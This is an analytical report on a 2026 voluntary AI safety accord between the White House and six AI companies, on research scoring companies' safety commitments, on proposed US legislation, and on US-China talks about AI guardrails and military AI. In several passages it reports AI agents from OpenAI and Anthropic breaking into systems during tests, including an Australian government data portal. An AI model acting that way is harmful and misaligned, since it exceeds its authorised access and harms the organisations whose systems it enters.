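Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start" and Senator Elizabeth Warren calling self-regulation a "recipe for disaster". Whether a start is enough depends on how quickly further safeguards follow. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of incidents like the summer's hacks would grow as models improved. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior safety job at OpenAI, said that new generations of models were arriving within weeks of each other. At that rate, a company could release several models between annual audits.

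The best evidence for Trump's view that AI companies can police themselves is what two of them had already done. Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Nobody forced the companies to make these costly decisions, but the leaders of both were publicly worried about AI. It would be risky to assume that the other four signatories would do the same.

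### How companies have kept earlier promises

The accord has a direct precedent. In 2023 Biden obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including five of the six that signed Trump's accord, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well the companies had kept those commitments.

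The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had let outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team then discussed the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. The five companies that later signed Trump's accord scored above average, earning 107 of 150 points between them, or 71%.

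The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The low scores are a problem for Trump, who refused to work with China partly because he feared giving away secrets. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

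A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Some high marks are also generous, because companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio.

The scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing much of what they promised. The Associated Press noted that companies were also already taking some of the steps in Trump's accord.

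*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later study closer to the accord's subject, assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have written much better policies using only existing practices.

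Two of the criteria resemble the accord's provisions for an internal checking team and a board committee. The table compares the six signatories on these two criteria and on the 2023 commitments.

| Company | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Internal audit (Stelling and colleagues) | Board oversight of risk (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 0% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 25% | 25% |
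| Google | 77% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | Did not sign | 10% | 10% or less |

Anthropic scored 75% on outside audits for promising a review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company follows its own procedures. OpenAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The accord also lacks this promise, which may be its most important omission.

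Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. But their scores suggest that the accord would require real changes from most of its signatories if they took it seriously, which counts in its favour.

The same study shows how easily a company can weaken a promise. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it had removed that commitment from its policy. Google DeepMind had said that it "will" update its safety arguments in light of new tests, then changed the word to "may". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, although it explained its reasons at length.

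Competition makes this worse, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), because when one company relaxes its standards, its rivals have a reason to relax theirs. Trump's argument about China is similar, in that he would not accept restraints that a competitor could ignore. Unlike a voluntary accord, a law would relieve American companies of that worry about each other.

### Developers outside the accord

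The accord binds no Chinese developer. The government's review also seems to exclude Chinese models, since Nolan's sources understood that it covered only closed models, and the leading Chinese ones are mostly open-weight. Neither measure would help if a Chinese AI agent hacked an American hospital, even if Google and OpenAI had kept their promises.

Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Z.ai and 01.AI, were among the 20 companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish a safety policy and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three had published a policy. Five of the other 17 companies hadn't either.

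The accord may also be little help in talks with Beijing. Yuyuantantian, the account linked to Chinese state media, had asked the United States to show that its safety rules worked on its own companies before the two sides discussed anything substantial. Promises without penalties or published results would probably not satisfy that demand.

### What followed the signing

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was considering a board to police AI safety and would soon name an official to lead AI policy.

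On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four government officials. They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Reuters had expected to become Trump's chief AI adviser; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group's task is not to police safety but to coordinate government policy so that America keeps its lead in AI, and to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

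Ferguson is supposed to promote the dominance of companies he is also investigating. Soon after the White House lunch, his agency, the FTC, announced that it was looking into possible harm to consumers from the products of several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC could still give the accord some force. It can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise about safety may count as deception, though this is harder to prove when the promise is vague.

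In October, the companies gave uneven accounts of what they were doing. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would embed them in the company. Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Meta pointed to its updated safety standards, and Google to a post by Pichai. Nvidia and SpaceX did not answer the Associated Press's questions.

On 3 December officials met the six companies again, and this time they set dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

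| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The dates are the most practical improvement to the accord so far, because journalists and Congress can check whether they are met. They also show that the accord required little in its first two months. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to measure the companies against. CNA's account mentions no completed audit, no plan to publish one and no penalty for missing a deadline.

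### Prospects for a law

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November and will take over in January. Freedom Bunker, relaying Reuters, reports that they plan many AI bills. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and she wants clearer rules on when companies must pay for harm. She also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill contains much of the accord, including internal risk management and outside evaluation.

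Before the election, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating a bill stronger than the voluntary safeguards. It would let the government block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. A House bill from one Democrat and one Republican would allow the secretary of homeland security to order a company to shut down an AI system. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator for Michigan, campaigned for a separate agency that could inspect laboratories and order a pause.

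OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have worried most openly about AI, also want legislation. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would turn several state rules into national ones (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In October, a bill that Anthropic drafted was circulating in Congress. Sacks objected that it counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model and would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). About 2,900 chips can perform that many operations in 100 days, so he had reason to expect smaller companies to reach that threshold.

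Sacks's larger fear is censorship. On a podcast released on 7 November, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve models, and that its officials would refuse approval until a company dealt with "disinformation" and dissenting opinions. A power to block models could invite that kind of abuse. The danger would be smaller if the law covered only hacking, weapons and loss of control, and let companies appeal to a judge. Anthropic, which got 90 minutes' notice from the Commerce Department, might well have preferred such a law.

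Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. A compromise that both Cruz and Klobuchar can support is therefore more likely to become law than an agency with the powers El-Sayed wants.

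## Did the refusal last?

Trump kept refusing to share technology with China, but he softened on safety rules. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Neither government seems to have published what the guardrails are.

### Before the meeting

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two governments to use the SI Dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The September documents had mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. What Bessent added was close to what Singer had proposed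 in the spring.

Six days later Washington tightened its chip controls by requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was restricting China's access to computing power while he prepared to discuss AI safety with Beijing.

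China's reaction is some evidence on whether it wants safety talks for their own sake, as Singer believes, or mainly as a way to get chips, as McGuire suspects. The Chinese commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Three days after the announcement, Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety, which slightly favours Singer's view. But a government that wanted only chips might also have kept talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so.

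### What Trump said on 19 and 20 November

The news from Shenzhen seemed contradictory because Trump rejected global rules on AI but backed an arrangement between the United States and China. Euronews reported the rejection on 19 November in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and Trump announced guardrails with Xi a day later.

At the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States and China, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it". He had taken the same position at the UN in September, where he also used the word "globalist".

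His talks with Xi that day were private, and the fullest account of them is Chinese. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This alone would be weak evidence of a change, because Beijing had reported a similar wish from Trump after the September summit, and two days later he told reporters that he would rather not "integrate".

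In November, after the summit, Trump himself told Fox News, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He said that he and Xi would "work together on reasonable regulations", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November he said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and announced the joint guardrails. An NPR report carried by the radio station KJZZ noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

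It isn't clear that he meant one set of rules for both countries. Two governments that want moderate regulation could each pass their own laws and exchange information, which is roughly what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". "Guardrails" is also vague, since Trump had used the word for the US Justice Department in September.

"Too super" was an offhand remark and may have been partly a joke about the name. But in September Trump had called fears about AI a hoax, and the best case for racing ahead of China depends on the danger being small. If he now thinks AI could be too powerful, he has a reason to want an agreement. In September he did not have that reason, or did not admit to it.

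### Why two countries and not the world?

Trump said on 20 November that the United States was leading, China was second, and no other country was close. If that's right, a rule between the two would cover nearly all frontier models, and a global body would mostly add governments that have no such models. Trump didn't make this argument, but it would explain how he could reject "globalist" rules and accept joint ones within two days.

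Xi wants shared governance rules and technical standards, which he called for in July, and his government is building the World AI Cooperation Organization. Trump's position leaves little chance that the United States will join the organization or accept binding rules from the UN.

A two-country arrangement has the drawback that accidents also happen in other countries. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia, for example, when OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged the hack.

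### The understanding on military AI

Bessent described the most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

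The military understanding is also less well documented than the 2024 agreement, which the Biden White House published in its account of the meeting. On 20 November the Trump White House issued a fact sheet about the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), but VOA reported the following week that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did sign a declaration in Shenzhen promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, so the leaders could put a security promise in writing when they wanted to.

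Bessent also gave two versions of the understanding in the same interview, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to be involved whenever an AI system chose a target, while the second would allow a general to order an attack and leave the drones to choose all the targets. Udinmwen pointed out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough.

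Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the narrower version. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. Liao told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on AI recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is "involved" in the decision but may do little more than accept the recommendation.

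Liao also said researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. The SI Dialogue could develop these scenarios without either side revealing how its models are built. For instance, officials could ask what each navy would do if the other's unmanned boat fired by mistake.

Bessent was much less conciliatory about Chinese AI in general. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He was wrong about the attacks, since the best-known ones that summer came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during tests. His claim was also odd for the official in charge of discussing runaway agents with Beijing, because a useful discussion would have to begin with the American cases.

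### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The two governments had promised to hold another exchange on AI in November. 余 reported that they had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing for it through the trade negotiations. Their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda, topics and participants.

No public report that this session took place seems to have appeared by early December, which is slight evidence that it did not happen. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) shows that China's commerce ministry announced the first session at a press conference on 24 September, soon after the talks. But that session was part of a larger round of trade talks, and a separate meeting of officials could more easily go unnoticed.

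A postponement would not necessarily break the September promise. According to 余, the two sides had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter, so they have until the end of December. They could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. That would satisfy the wording of the promise, but the presidents had an hour and also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran, so their conversation is a poor substitute for a day of talks between people who test models.

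There is no public sign that the incident channel is working either. On 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't give these details. The governments may have settled them privately, but AI companies and hospitals can't plan around a procedure they haven't seen.

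In November, Bessent answered a couple of the questions that the September texts left open. He spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents and said each side should be able to send them about its own models. Washington would then be expected to warn Beijing promptly if an American AI agent broke into the hospital in Chengdu. The word "serious" also restores some kind of threshold, which the September agreement had dropped.

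Nobody has defined "serious", though. Stephen Wu, who runs the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether the term "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that a hotline was "a step in the right direction". He added that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. The Straits Times carried both comments before the summit, and the summit's public results don't resolve either issue.

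### Reversal, or the same talks in warmer words?

| Meaning of "working with China" | Trump in September | Trump in November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing AI jointly | "I would rather not integrate" | "Whoever wins SI wins" | None |
| Sharing technology | "You don't open it up to each other" | Only "older chips" for China | None |
| Slowing down together | "Not going to be putting on brakes" | No rules that "destroy trillions of dollars of value" | Little, if any |
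| Agreeing on safety rules | "I didn't want to do anything" | "Joint guardrails" and "reasonable regulations" | Large, but only in words so far |

Trump became, if anything, stricter on technology. On 20 November he said that he would accept selling China no chips at all, though he pointed out that China would then make its own. He also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. In a Fox News interview that week, however, he had suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

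Observers disagreed about how much had changed. NPR called the guardrails "a new move" from a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China win. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai saw continuity, telling Global Times that the two presidents had already reached a consensus in Beijing and Washington on a range of issues and that officials now needed to carry it out. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, took a middle position. He said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States seems to want to manage AI's risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

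Cui's reading fits the evidence best. Trump narrowed his refusal by dropping the part that had always been vaguest, his reluctance to agree on safety rules, and keeping the parts about technology and speed. NPR is right that his language changed, since "I didn't want to do anything" and "joint guardrails" can't describe the same policy. But Wu's description is closer to what the two governments had done by early December, because the dialogue and the channel both date from September. The later additions were an unwritten understanding about military AI and Bessent's hope of exchanging testing methods.

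Trump's reasons for softening are harder to establish. His party had just lost the midterm elections, in which AI was an issue, and NPR linked the announcement to growing technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, offered a different explanation. He thought Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks about AI. In September Trump had cited the same lead as his reason for not wanting to do anything. Chan still thought a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

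### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne described was about trade. The two countries still had to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods and decide what to do about their trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027.

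AI might come up in the "action plan" for stable relations that the leaders promised in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese account. But George Chen of the Asia Group thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he suggested both sides might start with something relatively easy, to show results and build trust. Bessent, who negotiates on both trade and AI, said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view".
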